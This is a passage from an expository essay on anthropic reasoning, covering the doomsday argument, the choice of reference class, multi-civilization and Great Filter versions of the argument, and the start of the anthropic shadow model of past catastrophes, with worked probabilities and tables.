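A reference class can end even if our descendants survive. *Homo sapiens* would end if they became a different species, though the genus might continue. Neal points out that people may start implanting computers in their brains before they colonize the galaxy. If such people don't count as members of the class, a small total membership is no reason to doubt that colonization will happen. The class of people who know the argument would stop growing if everyone forgot it, perhaps because someone had refuted it.

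The 380-year limit doesn't conflict with the other two, because it concerns a different event. But *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of *Homo*. If it dies out without descendants, the genus ends on the same day, and the table gives two different limits for that day.

### Counting moments instead of people

Bostrom's theory of observation selection effects starts with the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), which applies SSA to observer-moments instead of whole observers. One reason to count moments is that lives differ in length. Ćirković points out in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that the doomsday argument's conclusion could be correct because humans became immortal and stopped having children. The total number of humans would then stay small even though humanity had not died out.

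Less extreme changes matter too. A steady population of 10.4 billion could have 130 million births a year and lifespans of 80 years, or 13 million births a year and lifespans of 800 years. The long-lived population takes ten times as long to reach any given number of births, but both populations accumulate moments at the same rate.

Bostrom doesn't specify how long a moment lasts, since any length gives the same answers if it is short enough for the problem and the same for everyone. He suggests measuring moments by the amount of experience instead of by the clock, so if a computer ran a copy of someone's mind at twice the normal speed, the copy would have twice as many moments per hour.

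Counting moments instead of people also lets us put two moments of the same person in different reference classes, and Bostrom uses this to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion.

### The observation equation

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom returns to the Incubator, but now each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when he can see his beard. (As before, heads means one black-bearded man and tails means one man with each colour of beard, the reverse of Bostrom's version.) If each hour counts as one moment, heads gives two moments and tails gives four.

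Bostrom's observation equation gives the probability that a moment with evidence e should assign to a hypothesis h. In simplified notation, it is

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(w) / n.

- Σ means adding up one term for every possible observer-moment that has evidence e and for which h is true. A possible moment is one that exists in at least one of the worlds under consideration, whether or not that world is the real one.
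- w is the possible world that contains the moment, and P(w) is the prior probability of that world.
- n is the number of moments in that world that belong to the moment's reference class, including the moment itself.
- γ is the same sum taken over every possible moment with evidence e, whether or not h is true. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1.

The blog post *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016) explains P(w)/n as the prior probability of "being" a particular moment. It divides each world's probability equally among the members of a class in that world, which makes the equation the ordinary formula for conditional probability.

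Suppose a man has just seen that his beard is black. This evidence occurs in two possible moments, one in the heads world and one in the tails world, and each world has a prior probability of 1/2. If the reference class includes every moment, the number of moments in the class, n, is 2 for heads and 4 for tails. If the class includes only moments in which a man knows his beard is black, n is 1 in both worlds.

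| Reference class | Term for heads | Term for tails | γ | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moments | 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 | 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Only moments that know of a black beard | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Putting all moments in one class gives the same result as SSA, including the shift towards smaller populations that drives the doomsday argument. The shift disappears with the narrower class. This is not an effect of SIA, because a man who is still in the dark gives heads a probability of 1/2 with either class.

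### Why the class may change when the lights come on

Earlier, Bayes' theorem seemed to force the man to raise his confidence in heads to 2/3 once he saw that his beard was black.

Bostrom replies that Bayes' theorem applies in this way only if the man has gained information and lost none. In the dark, he knew that "this moment is one that doesn't know its beard colour". Once the lights are on, that is no longer true, and "this moment" refers to a different moment. He has therefore lost information as well as gained it, and he may evaluate his later evidence using a different reference class. Bostrom doesn't claim that he must, so someone who accepts the 2/3 can keep every moment in one class.

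Changing reference classes can lead a man to accept a sure loss. In the dark, each man thinks heads has a probability of 2/3 if his beard is black. He should be glad to pay $66 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads, with a full refund if his beard turns out to be white. When the lights come on, the black-bearded man gives heads a probability of only 1/2, so he should be glad to sell the ticket for $51. He loses $15 whichever way the coin landed. This result is awkward for Bostrom, who argued for SSA partly on the grounds that it avoids sure losses to a bookmaker.

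It is less awkward for the doomsday argument. Nobody has ever started out not knowing their birth rank and then learned it, so nobody could have bought the ticket.

### The widest class

Bostrom limits the choice of class by looking at what goes wrong at each extreme. The widest class contains every observer-moment, and using it brings back all the results of the Adam and Eve cases. Adam should expect a wounded deer, and Eve shouldn't worry about pregnancy.

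A narrower class avoids this. While Adam waits for the deer, he doesn't know whether it will come, but any descendants of his would know that it didn't. If Adam's class includes only moments when the observer is uncertain about the deer, the billions of later people have no effect on n, and the probability of a deer stays at one in ten thousand.

Bostrom treats this limit as optional. Leslie was willing to accept most of the strange results, and Bostrom has no proof that accepting them is irrational.

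### The narrowest class and deluded observers

At the other extreme, a moment's class contains only moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from it, so an observer could not tell which of them they were experiencing. A moment with a sore toe and a moment with a sore finger would be in different classes. This definition is simple and precise, and it avoids the Adam and Eve results, but Bostrom rejects it because it would make theories about a very large universe impossible to test.

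The problem comes from deluded observers, whom Bostrom calls "freak observers". They form by chance, as in the earlier example of the cosmic background radiation, where someone measures 2.7 kelvin whatever the true temperature is. The radiation from a black hole, for instance, has a tiny chance of including a human brain in any given state.

Assuming our observations are accurate doesn't solve the problem. As Bostrom notes, random processes would also produce real instruments in unusual surroundings, so someone would correctly read 3.1 kelvin in a universe where the normal value is 2.7. The problem extends beyond astronomy, since every other kind of observation would also happen somewhere. Even the evidence that the universe is so large would be open to doubt.

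Broken equipment, incompetence and fraud also produce misleading results, so Neal thinks there is no need to imagine brains coming out of black holes. He puts the chance that an observation is wrong at at least one in a billion in almost every case. If there are more than a billion inhabited planets in the observable universe, as he thinks quite likely, many astronomers have probably made badly misleading observations.

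The observation equation shows why the narrowest class can't deal with this. If a world w contains n moments with exactly your evidence, those moments are your entire class in that world, so each contributes P(w)/n and together they contribute P(w). Worlds with at least one such moment therefore keep their prior probabilities relative to each other, whether nearly everyone in them sees what you see or only one deluded person does.

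Bostrom gives a smaller example with three rooms, each containing one man. Under one theory, two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard. Under the other, one has a black beard and two have white beards. The theories start out equally likely, and each man can see his own beard. A black-bearded man ought to favour the theory with more black beards. If his reference class includes all three men, the terms add up to 2 × 1/6 for that theory and 1/6 for its rival, so its probability rises to 2/3. If the class includes only black-bearded men, the sums are 2 × 1/4 and 1/2, which are equal, so the probability stays at 1/2.

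The class needs to be only slightly wider than the narrowest one to solve the problem. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, Bostrom considers adding moments that differ a little from your own, such as those of people who got slightly different readings. If the true temperature is 2.7 kelvin, readings cluster around 2.7, so a large share of this class has your exact evidence. If it is 3.1, the only people with readings near 2.7 are deluded or in very unusual places, and their readings don't cluster around yours.

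### A class in between

Many classes lie between these extremes, and the doomsday argument works with only some of them. In the earlier example, the ordinary evidence gave a 5 percent chance that there will be 200 billion humans and a 95 percent chance that there will be 200 trillion. Suppose the first 200 billion people all belong to the reference class, but only some of those born later do.

| Share of later people in the class | Size of the class if 200 trillion people are born | Probability of 200 billion humans |
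|---|---|---|
| All | 200 trillion | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 trillion | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 billion | 9.5% |
| None | 200 billion | 5% |

If none of the later people count, the reference class is the same size on both hypotheses, and birth rank doesn't affect the forecast. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* gives some reasons for leaving them out. People in the distant future may have very different beliefs and care about very different questions, and their minds may even run on something other than brains. To get the 98 percent, a person has to put all of these people in her own class, which Bostrom considers a very strong assumption.

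This blocks the doomsday argument without refuting it. Bostrom shows that nobody has to include the later people, but not that including them is wrong. He also thinks the argument still counts more strongly against the hypothesis that huge numbers of people *like us* will exist than against the hypothesis that huge numbers of humans will exist in some form.

The reasons for leaving later people out are weaker here than in Adam's case. Adam's descendants know that no deer came. Someone born in 50,000 years will know that humanity survived until then but may still wonder how much longer it will last, much as people do today. Whether that person belongs in our class depends on how similar their mind and concerns are to ours, and Bostrom gives no measure of similarity. He requires only that the differences we use to separate moments be relevant to the problem and not arbitrary.

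He suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ. He briefly considers a rule that might settle the matter, which is to use whichever method would be correct for the largest share of the moments that use it. But it is hard to say which moments use the same method, and calculating the expected share requires probabilities that depend on the method chosen.

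### Bostrom's test for sound arguments

If reasonable people can choose different reference classes, an argument that works for only a few classes will persuade only the people who chose them. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* therefore tests whether a use of observation selection effects is scientifically sound by checking whether it gives roughly the same result for every class a reasonable person could adopt.

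The conclusion that we are probably not deluded observers depends little on the choice of reference class, since it holds for any non-arbitrary class at least slightly wider than the narrowest. The same is true of an explanation Bostrom offers for why drivers so often seem to be in the slow lane. Slow lanes contain more cars, so more of drivers' moments happen there. This explanation holds unless moments in fast lanes are much more likely to belong to the driver's reference class, for example because people in slow lanes become too bored to think.

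Arguments about evolution depend a little more on the reference class. Carter argued that we can infer how many improbable steps the evolution of intelligent life involved from how long it took on Earth. This wouldn't work if the class contained only moments in which observers believe their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, because a planet where evolution took 8 billion years would have no such moments. But that would be a strange class to choose.

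The doomsday argument and the Adam and Eve cases both do badly on this test. Bostrom concludes that no one is rationally obliged to accept the doomsday argument, although people who already use a very wide reference class should take it seriously.

The test is only as good as its standard for a reasonable class. Bostrom admits that it is hard to say what "reasonable" means here, apart from accepting what the evidence strongly supports. He avoids the widest class mainly because it leads to conclusions most people find incredible. Leslie found them credible, so for him the test doesn't count against the doomsday argument.

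### Neal's tenfold objection

Neal thinks the argument's biggest problem is its dependence on the reference class. He asks whether the class should include extinct species of *Homo*, or gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans. If the answer depends on how clever apes are, our estimate of the chance of colonizing the galaxy depends on research into whether apes can learn language. He says such changes could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten.

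A change of that size in the two-total example requires about 1.8 trillion extra past members. The class would then have 2 trillion members if humanity ends at 200 billion births, and 201.8 trillion if it reaches 200 trillion. Birth rank would favour the smaller total by a factor of about 100 instead of 1,000, and the probability of the smaller total would be 84 percent instead of 98 percent.

Neal rejects Bostrom's comparison of choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. A prior expresses beliefs about the world, such as how often asteroids hit the Earth, whereas deciding who counts as "human" expresses an ethical judgement, if anything. He doesn't think ethical judgements should affect predictions about spaceflight.

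Neal also suggests a class that reverses the argument. Since people have been discussing the doomsday argument together for years, perhaps the relevant unit is an intellectual community instead of a person. There used to be many separate communities, and modern communications have joined them into one. If civilization collapsed without killing everyone, there would be many again, whereas a civilization able to colonize the galaxy would probably stay in touch. Collapse therefore means a larger class, and SSA favours smaller ones, so we should be *more* confident that humanity will colonize the galaxy. Neal doesn't endorse this conclusion, but he argues that defenders of the doomsday argument need a reason to rule the class out.

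Adding SIA to SSA makes the choice of reference class irrelevant, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence. Suppose that under some hypothesis, the reference class has C observers, D of whom have exactly your evidence. SSA gives a likelihood of D/C, which depends on the class. SIA multiplies this by C, leaving D, which is the same for every such class. The reference class is therefore a problem mainly for people who accept SSA and reject SIA.

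### Ranking people by latitude

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Fergus Simpson (2016) defends the doomsday argument by ranking people by where they were born instead of when. He imagines numbering everyone northward from the South Pole, knowing nothing about what lies north of his own birthplace at about 56°N. His rank is then a reasonable estimate of how many people were born further north.

Simpson could rank himself among everyone in the world, or among Europeans, Britons, Scots, or people born in the same hospital. Each class gives a different number, but he sees no problem with that, because each number is an estimate for its own class. The number of Scots born to the north of him, for example, differs from the number of Europeans born to the north of him.

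He warns against choosing a class by looking for a nearby landmark. Few people live between him and the nearby Mediterranean, but that doesn't mean few people live to the north of him. Similarly, the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect humanity to end soon, because history always contains some recent landmark and we can't see the ones just ahead of us.

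This warning counts against the 380-year limit for people who know the doomsday argument, because 1983 is a very recent landmark. A defender of that reference class could answer that it isn't arbitrary, because only its members can do the calculation.

Simpson's analogy works well when the classes contain different people, but less well when they share the same future members. A Scot born at 56°N has the same people to his north whether he counts Scots or Britons, because everyone born in Britain north of that line is born in Scotland. But roughly 3.5 million people live in the part of Scotland south of the line, and roughly 65 million live in the part of Britain south of it. If population is a fair guide to births, his rank among Scots, counting from the south, is close to the number of people born north of him, while his rank among Britons is many times that number.

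The same thing happens with *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo* if humans leave no descendants of another species. The two classes have different pasts and the same future, so they give two estimates of the same quantity.

### A chain of proportions

Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. Their method is full indexical conditioning (FIC). Like Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), it takes all of a person's memories as evidence. Neal considers only how probable it is that someone with those memories exists. FIC also considers how probable it is that this person would be the one picked from the reference class. For a reasoner called Alice, the likelihood is

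P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is picked, given that she exists).

Brewer and colleagues don't think anyone literally picks Alice. They compare the situation to a professor writing a program to analyse its user's memories without being able to predict which observer will use it. They add that the reference class has no special connection with consciousness, since one could use the same method to learn about rocks in general from a single rock. This partly answers Neal's complaint about ethical judgements, because on this view including someone in the class isn't a judgement about whether they matter.

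In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance, ε, of having exactly her characteristics. The likelihood is therefore

(Welsh population × ε) × 1 / (Welsh population + US population),

which is proportional to the Welsh share of the two populations. If Alice started out thinking that every possible share was equally likely, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

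Now suppose the reference class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The denominator is larger, so the likelihood seems to have changed. But Brewer and colleagues rewrite it as a chain:

Welsh share of the class = UK share of the class × Welsh share of the UK.

Alice's birth in Wales is evidence that each of these shares is large. As long as her prior beliefs about the two shares are independent, she reaches the same conclusion about the Welsh share of the UK as she would if the class were the UK alone. However, the class must be at least as large as the group she is asking about. If it contained only Alice, the second factor would vanish and FIC would turn into FNC. They conclude that, under this condition, the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion.

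They treat the doomsday argument in the same way. Alice's share of *Homo sapiens* is 1/N, where N is the total number of *Homo sapiens* who will ever live, so FIC gives the usual likelihood. Her share of the genus is

1/N × *Homo sapiens*' share of *Homo*,

which is 1 divided by the total for the genus. Alice can therefore run two doomsday calculations at once, one for each group. Brewer and colleagues say that one could go on to all mammals or all animals. They note that wider classes come with larger birth ranks and therefore with more "optimistic" predictions for those classes.

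### One question, several answers

Predictions about different groups can differ without conflict. Mammals may well outlast humans, for example. But people who study the doomsday argument usually want to know how many humans will ever live. If the choice of class doesn't matter, the answer should be the same for every class that includes all humans.

The two-total example is different. Suppose the class includes some past members who are not *Homo sapiens*. The likelihood is then 1 divided by the size of the whole class, and the prior probability of 200 billion humans is still 5 percent.

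| Class | Other past members | Factor in favour of the smaller total | Probability of 200 billion humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | None | 1,000 | 98% |
| Genus *Homo* | 50 billion | 800 | 98% |
| A class that gives Neal's factor of ten | 1.8 trillion | 101 | 84% |
| All mammals | 200 quadrillion | 1.001 | 5% |

The figure for mammals is based on an assumed average of a billion births a year for 200 million years. Widening the reference class from the species to the genus makes almost no difference here, as Brewer and colleagues would expect, but widening it to all mammals removes the doomsday effect.

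This is because, in the chain of proportions, Alice's share of all mammals is 1/N multiplied by the human share of mammals. The number of past mammals is fixed, so if N is 1,000 times as large, the human share is almost 1,000 times as large, and the two changes nearly cancel. This didn't happen in the Welsh example because Alice's beliefs about the two shares were independent. But anyone with even a rough idea of how many mammals have lived can't have independent beliefs about N and the human share of mammals.

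Brewer and colleagues know that such connections matter. They say dependent priors are the norm in this kind of problem and give a formula with an extra factor to allow for them, but they don't apply it to extinct relatives or other animals. They offer only intuitive arguments that a sufficiently large class is always good enough, and leave the formal theory of reference classes for later work.

Their method shows what each choice of class implies. Someone who counts herself as a random human gets the full doomsday effect, while someone who counts herself as a random mammal ends up with the 5 percent she started with, the same result she would get by adding SIA.

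## If there are many civilizations

So far the reference class has contained only creatures from Earth. If the universe holds many other civilizations, and their members also belong in the class, a low birth rank is no longer evidence that humanity in particular will end early, though it may still be evidence that most civilizations end early.

### Every civilization has early members

Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations, and half end after 200 billion births and half after 200 trillion. Someone who knows only that they belong to one of the 1,000 should be almost certain that theirs is long-lived, because the long-lived civilizations contain 99.9 percent of all the people. Then they learn that they are among the first 200 billion people born in their civilization. Every civilization has exactly 200 billion such people, so the chance that theirs is long-lived falls to one half, the fraction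 of civilizations that are long-lived.

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin work through this calculation in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006). The calculation resembles the way SIA cancels the doomsday argument for a single civilization, but it counts only people who really exist, so someone who rejects SIA can still accept it. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin believe the other civilizations exist because of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast for a period. Most versions of the theory imply an infinite universe in which every physically possible history happens somewhere.

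Garisto's prisoner reasoned the same way when there were known numbers of small and large cellblocks. But nobody knows what fraction of civilizations last long, and our birth rank is evidence about that fraction. If long-lived civilizations were common, nearly everyone would live late in one of them, and we don't. This suggests that long-lived civilizations are rare, a conclusion Knobe and colleagues call "universal doomsday".

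The universal version changes which dangers we should worry about. An asteroid heading for Earth threatens only us, so our birth rank gives us no reason to think such an impact more likely. But our rank does give us reason to think that solar systems generally form with more asteroids than astronomers expect, because civilizations everywhere would then die younger.

### The chance of being early

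Knobe and colleagues concluded that almost all civilizations are probably short-lived. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, objected that they had treated the fraction of short-lived civilizations as if it were the probability of a hypothesis, when they should have compared different hypotheses about the fraction. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, made that comparison and got a milder result.

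Write f for the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and R for the population of a long-lived civilization divided by that of a short-lived one. (R stood for birth rank in earlier sections.)

1. A short-lived civilization has S members in total, and a long-lived one has R × S.
2. The average civilization therefore has (1 − f) × S + f × R × S members.
3. In every civilization, S of the members are early.
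4. Under SSA, the likelihood of being early is S divided by the average in step 2, which gives

P(early | f) = 1 / (1 + f(R − 1)).

A plausible value for R is a billion. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum (2004) estimates that about 1 percent of the galaxy's 100 billion stars have planets suitable for colonies, which would give a galactic civilization a billion worlds like ours. If half of all civilizations grew to that size, the likelihood of being early would be about one in 500 million. If only one in a billion did, the likelihood would be about one half.

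Gerig and colleagues first suppose that f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so our civilization starts with a 50 percent chance of being long-lived. After taking our early rank into account, the chance is the average of f, with each value weighted by its likelihood:

Suppose there are many civilizations, all with the same number of early people. Short-lived civilizations have no one after that, while long-lived ones have R times as many people in total. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and treat every value of f from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. If we reason as though we were chosen at random from all the people in all the civilizations, then the probability that our civilization is long-lived, given that we are early, is P(long-lived | early) = ∫ f / (1 + f(R − 1)) df ÷ ∫ 1 / (1 + f(R − 1)) df = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1), where both integrals run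 from 0 to 1.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so the chance is 4.8 percent. If R is a million, the chance is 7 percent. The formula also reproduces Garisto's factor of about 6 when R is 1,000.

With only one civilization and the same even odds, the chance of a long future would have been one in a billion. The result is much milder with many civilizations because the uniform prior gives little probability to the tiny values of f, the fraction of civilizations that last long, that would best explain our rank. After the update, each tenfold range of f from 1 down to one in a billion has about the same probability, so there is still an 11 percent chance that f is more than a tenth.

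### Milder and harsher priors

The forecast depends mainly on the prior probability given to very small values of f, the fraction of civilizations that grow large. Gerig and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that only a billionth of civilizations grow large. That belief alone limits the chance of a long future to one in a thousand.

They try several priors, most of which involve threats that every civilization has to survive. The table shows the results of their formulas when R is a billion.

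| Assumption | Chance that ours is long-lived, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Half of civilizations are known to be long-lived | 50% | 50% |
| All civilizations share the same fate, with even odds | 50% | One in a billion |
| One threat, with any survival rate equally likely | 50% | 4.8% |
| Two such threats | 25% | 0.5% |
| Three such threats | 12.5% | 0.07% |
| Half survive each threat; about three threats expected, and large numbers very unlikely (a bell curve) | About 40% | 2 to 3% |
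| Half survive each threat; each extra threat is three-quarters as probable as the last | 40% | 0.0004% |
| Half survive each threat; each extra threat is a quarter as probable as the last | 86% | 67% |

(For the two 40 percent entries, Gerig and colleagues print about 80 percent, but their formulas give half that.)

The last two rows differ because every extra threat halves the chance of survival. If the probability of facing an extra threat falls by more than half with each threat added, long lists of threats matter little. If it falls more slowly, our early rank makes it likely that the list is very long.

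Gerig and colleagues conclude that the chance of long-term survival is a few percent if there are not too many threats. With a uniform prior for each threat, "not too many" means one, since two lower the chance to half a percent. The row where all civilizations share the same fate shows that the existence of other civilizations weakens the original argument only if their fates can differ.

Olum had earlier drawn a different conclusion from the same figures. Even if only 10 percent of existing civilizations have filled their galaxies, just one person in a hundred million belongs to a small civilization. He found it hard to believe that almost every civilization fails, and thought something might be wrong with anthropic reasoning or with our picture of the universe. His best guess at an explanation was a combination of obstacles. Nine obstacles that each stop 90 percent of civilizations would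 leave one in a billion.

### Whether SIA cancels the universal version

For a fixed number of civilizations, the total population is proportional to 1 + f(R − 1). SIA multiplies the prior probability of each value of f by this factor, which cancels the same factor in the denominator of the likelihood. Knobe and colleagues accept that SIA would therefore cancel every form of the doomsday argument. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about SIA and leave it out of their calculations.

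In his own paper, Gerig argues that the cancellation fails if the universe is large enough. He imagines a finite pool of possible people, perhaps 2^(10^15), a figure based on the possible connections in a human brain. In a small universe, creating more people improves your chance of being among them. But once there are so many people that everyone in the pool almost certainly exists, creating more makes no difference to that chance. Your existence then isn't evidence about how long civilizations last, so it no longer offsets your early rank, which still favours short-lived ones.

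Gerig acknowledges that his argument fails if the number of people who exist is always far smaller than the pool. The argument also treats you as a random pick among your copies. SIA as Bostrom defines it counts every observer, including duplicates, so someone who accepts it doesn't need the pool and can keep the cancellation.

### Simpson's 0.2 percent a year

Simpson also combines many civilizations with uncertainty about their size, but he reaches a definite annual risk. He imagines a million balls divided equally among an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 in each urn. Someone mixes all the balls together and draws number 20. If each urn held 20 balls, 50,000 balls would have that number. If each held 1,000, only 1,000 would. Drawing number 20 is therefore 50 times as likely if the urns were the smaller size.

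For civilizations, Simpson assumes that:

- Their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a power law with a minimum size, above which larger civilizations are steadily rarer.
- We know nothing about the minimum size, so its prior is proportional to 1 divided by that size.
- About 100 billion people have lived so far, give or take a factor of three.
- Births continue at 140 million a year.

These assumptions lead to the same probabilities as Gott's rule applied to births. Humanity would have a 50 percent chance of ending within about 700 years and a 13 percent chance of ending before 2100.

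Simpson writes in his abstract that a risk of 0.2 percent a year is a good approximation for this century, but in his conclusion he writes that the annual risk of global catastrophe "currently exceeds 0.2%". His assumptions support only the weaker statement. Dividing 140 million births by 100 billion gives 0.14 percent a year, and allowing for his uncertainty about past births raises it to 0.17 percent. "Catastrophe" in his model means the end of all human births, so the figure doesn't include disasters that people survive.

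Simpson stresses that his answer doesn't depend on how steeply the power law falls, but he requires it to fall steeply enough for civilizations to have a finite average size. Fewer than one civilization in a billion can then be a billion times as large as the smallest. Under the uniform prior that Gerig and colleagues use, half of civilizations are expected to be that large. So before any evidence is considered, Simpson's model largely excludes a universe in which civilizations either die young or fill their galaxies.

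Simpson claims that SIA makes no difference to his result, because a larger total number of observers can come from more civilizations instead of bigger ones. Suppose the universe contains 200 quadrillion people. They could belong to a million civilizations of 200 billion or to a thousand civilizations of 200 trillion. SIA favours neither possibility, since the total is the same. But a million people would have our birth rank in the first case, and only a thousand would in the second.

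The reasoning is correct as long as a universe with larger civilizations has correspondingly fewer of them. If there are a thousand civilizations whether they are large or small, SIA and our birth rank cancel as before. The number of planets where intelligent life evolves presumably doesn't depend on how long civilizations last, so a supporter of SIA has good reason to reject Simpson's assumption.

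Simpson also objects to the cancellation because applying SIA to a 1/N prior that stops at 10^100 people gives a 99 percent chance that our civilization's total is between 10^98 and 10^100, which he calls pathological. However, this is the probability before anyone considers their birth rank, and doing so restores the original prior.

### Grace's argument from SIA

Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* (2010) that SIA leads to a doomsday argument of its own. We see no sign that anyone has colonized the space around us, so very few lifeless planets can ever produce a civilization that does so. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever stops them the Great Filter. It could be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilizations like ours hardly ever go on to colonize space.

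Grace's model has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. One planet always reaches the last stage, and a filter stops the other two. The filter is equally likely to be in any of three places. If each planet has one unit of population at each stage it reaches, the results are as follows:

| Where the filter is | Total population | Population at our stage | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
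|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 3 | 1 | 35% | 20% |
| Between the early stage and ours | 5 | 1 | 21% | 20% |
| Between our stage and the last | 7 | 3 | 45% | 60% |

SIA weights the three possibilities by their total populations, 3, 5 and 7. Given that we are at the middle stage, the weights become 1, 1 and 3. If there were a million planets instead of three, the odds that the filter is ahead would be a million to two.

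In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explains why there is no cancellation in the filter model. In the ordinary doomsday argument, every possible history has exactly one person with your birth rank, and only the number of later people varies. In the filter model, the number of people at our stage varies too. SIA gives more weight to possibilities where that number is large. If many civilizations reach our stage but few reach the last one, most of them must fail in between.

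In the table, SSA without SIA also raises the probability of a filter ahead, but only from 33 to 45 percent. Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* reports that SSA, SIA and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) all tend to increase the expected size of the filters in our future. Under SSA, the increase depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, the probability stays at 33 percent.

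Brewer and colleagues reject the preference for crowded universes on which Grace's argument mostly depends. They consider someone who knows only that she exists and has no idea how often life begins. Under FNC, she should be 99.9 percent sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Under their own rule, full indexical conditioning, her existence is evidence only against rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. In Grace's model, their rule gives the same 45 percent as SSA if SSA's reference class includes all three stages.

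### What the empty sky has to show

Grace's argument requires the whole filter to have some minimum size. Otherwise SIA could favour a universe where most planets produce civilizations and most civilizations go on to colonize their galaxies. We can infer that minimum from the absence of visible civilizations only if colonizers would be noticeable. If they hide, or if astronomers haven't looked hard enough, the filter may be much smaller. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) finds the silence hard to reconcile with SIA unless something limits the number of observers, but acknowledges that searches have covered little of the space where signals might be.

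Simpson thinks our failure to detect other civilizations is uninformative. If self-copying probes had taken over the solar system's resources long ago, no one would have evolved here to notice. Observers therefore always find their own planet untouched, however common such probes are. He also estimates that, even on optimistic assumptions, the galaxy has no more than about 100 technological civilizations. The nearest would be thousands of light years away, so we shouldn't expect to have picked up its radio signals by chance.

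Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, include this selection effect in their version of the argument. They suppose that some civilizations expand between galaxies and occupy everything they reach, so that civilizations like ours can only arise in the space that is left. Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. The rate at which such civilizations appear is unknown, and Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude over a very wide range as equally likely. Under SIA, the probability of each value of q then changes from P(q) to something proportional to

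P(q) / q.

Someone who thought the fraction of civilizations that expand, q, was equally likely to be one half or one in a thousand should now be 99.8 percent sure of the lower value. If few civilizations expand, many can appear without filling the space where others like them might arise, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses with many civilizations.

This version requires us to know only that our own region is unoccupied. A complete survey of the sky that found nobody would leave the estimate of q unchanged. The argument does assume that fast expansion is possible. If Olson and Ord start out certain that civilizations expand too slowly or too rarely to matter, the shift disappears.

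A low q doesn't have to mean extinction, since civilizations might choose to stay at home. Olson and Ord show that this possibility doesn't remove the extra risk. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then deciding to expand, and the priors for the two are independent, SIA lowers both estimates. It also lowers the estimated chance of surviving each independent danger that all civilizations face. We could fully reverse this shift only by starting to expand ourselves.

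*SIA won't doom you*, an early reply to Grace, points out that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old our galaxy is. Olson and Ord's model also answers this objection, because it includes the age of the universe when humans appeared, 13.8 billion years, and they find that this age drops out of the result.

SIA also favours slow expansion, which leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Under SIA, someone who starts with even odds on top speeds of 10 and 90 percent of the speed of light should become about 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord propose this as a test. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, they would conclude that something is wrong with SIA or with their model, and the prediction of extra danger would lose its support too.

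Without SIA, we can infer little about our future from the fact that we see no other civilizations. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites estimates of how often life begins that span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Life may be so rare that nobody else is out there, and then we don't need a later filter to explain why we see no one. SIA makes such rarity very improbable, but the post argues that it even more strongly favours a universe full of simulated people who seem to be in our position. If we are probably among them, SIA doesn't imply that unsimulated civilizations at our stage are likely to fail.

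## Supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts and the missing record of fatal events

A second argument relies on the record of past disasters, rather than on people's place in human history as the doomsday argument does. Geologists estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting old craters and layers of ash. They could never find an event that permanently wiped out life on Earth, because no one would be alive to look for it. Ćirković and colleagues call this gap in the record the anthropic shadow and argue that it makes people underestimate the danger from such events. Thomas argues that the gap makes no difference.

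### The 5.5-fold gap

The model in *Anthropic Shadow* covers a single type of catastrophe over a fixed stretch of time. The catastrophe has a chance P of happening, and if it happens, humans survive it with a chance Q. This allows three outcomes:

- No catastrophe happens, with probability 1 − P.
- A catastrophe happens and humans survive, with probability P × Q.
- A catastrophe happens and kills everyone, with probability P × (1 − Q).

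Only the first two leave anyone to look back. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an eruption on the scale of Toba, an Indonesian supervolcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it. Out of 2,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 would have no eruption. The other 1,000 would have one, and people would survive on 100 of them. Of the 1,100 planets still inhabited, 100, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, one in two, is 5.5 times as high.

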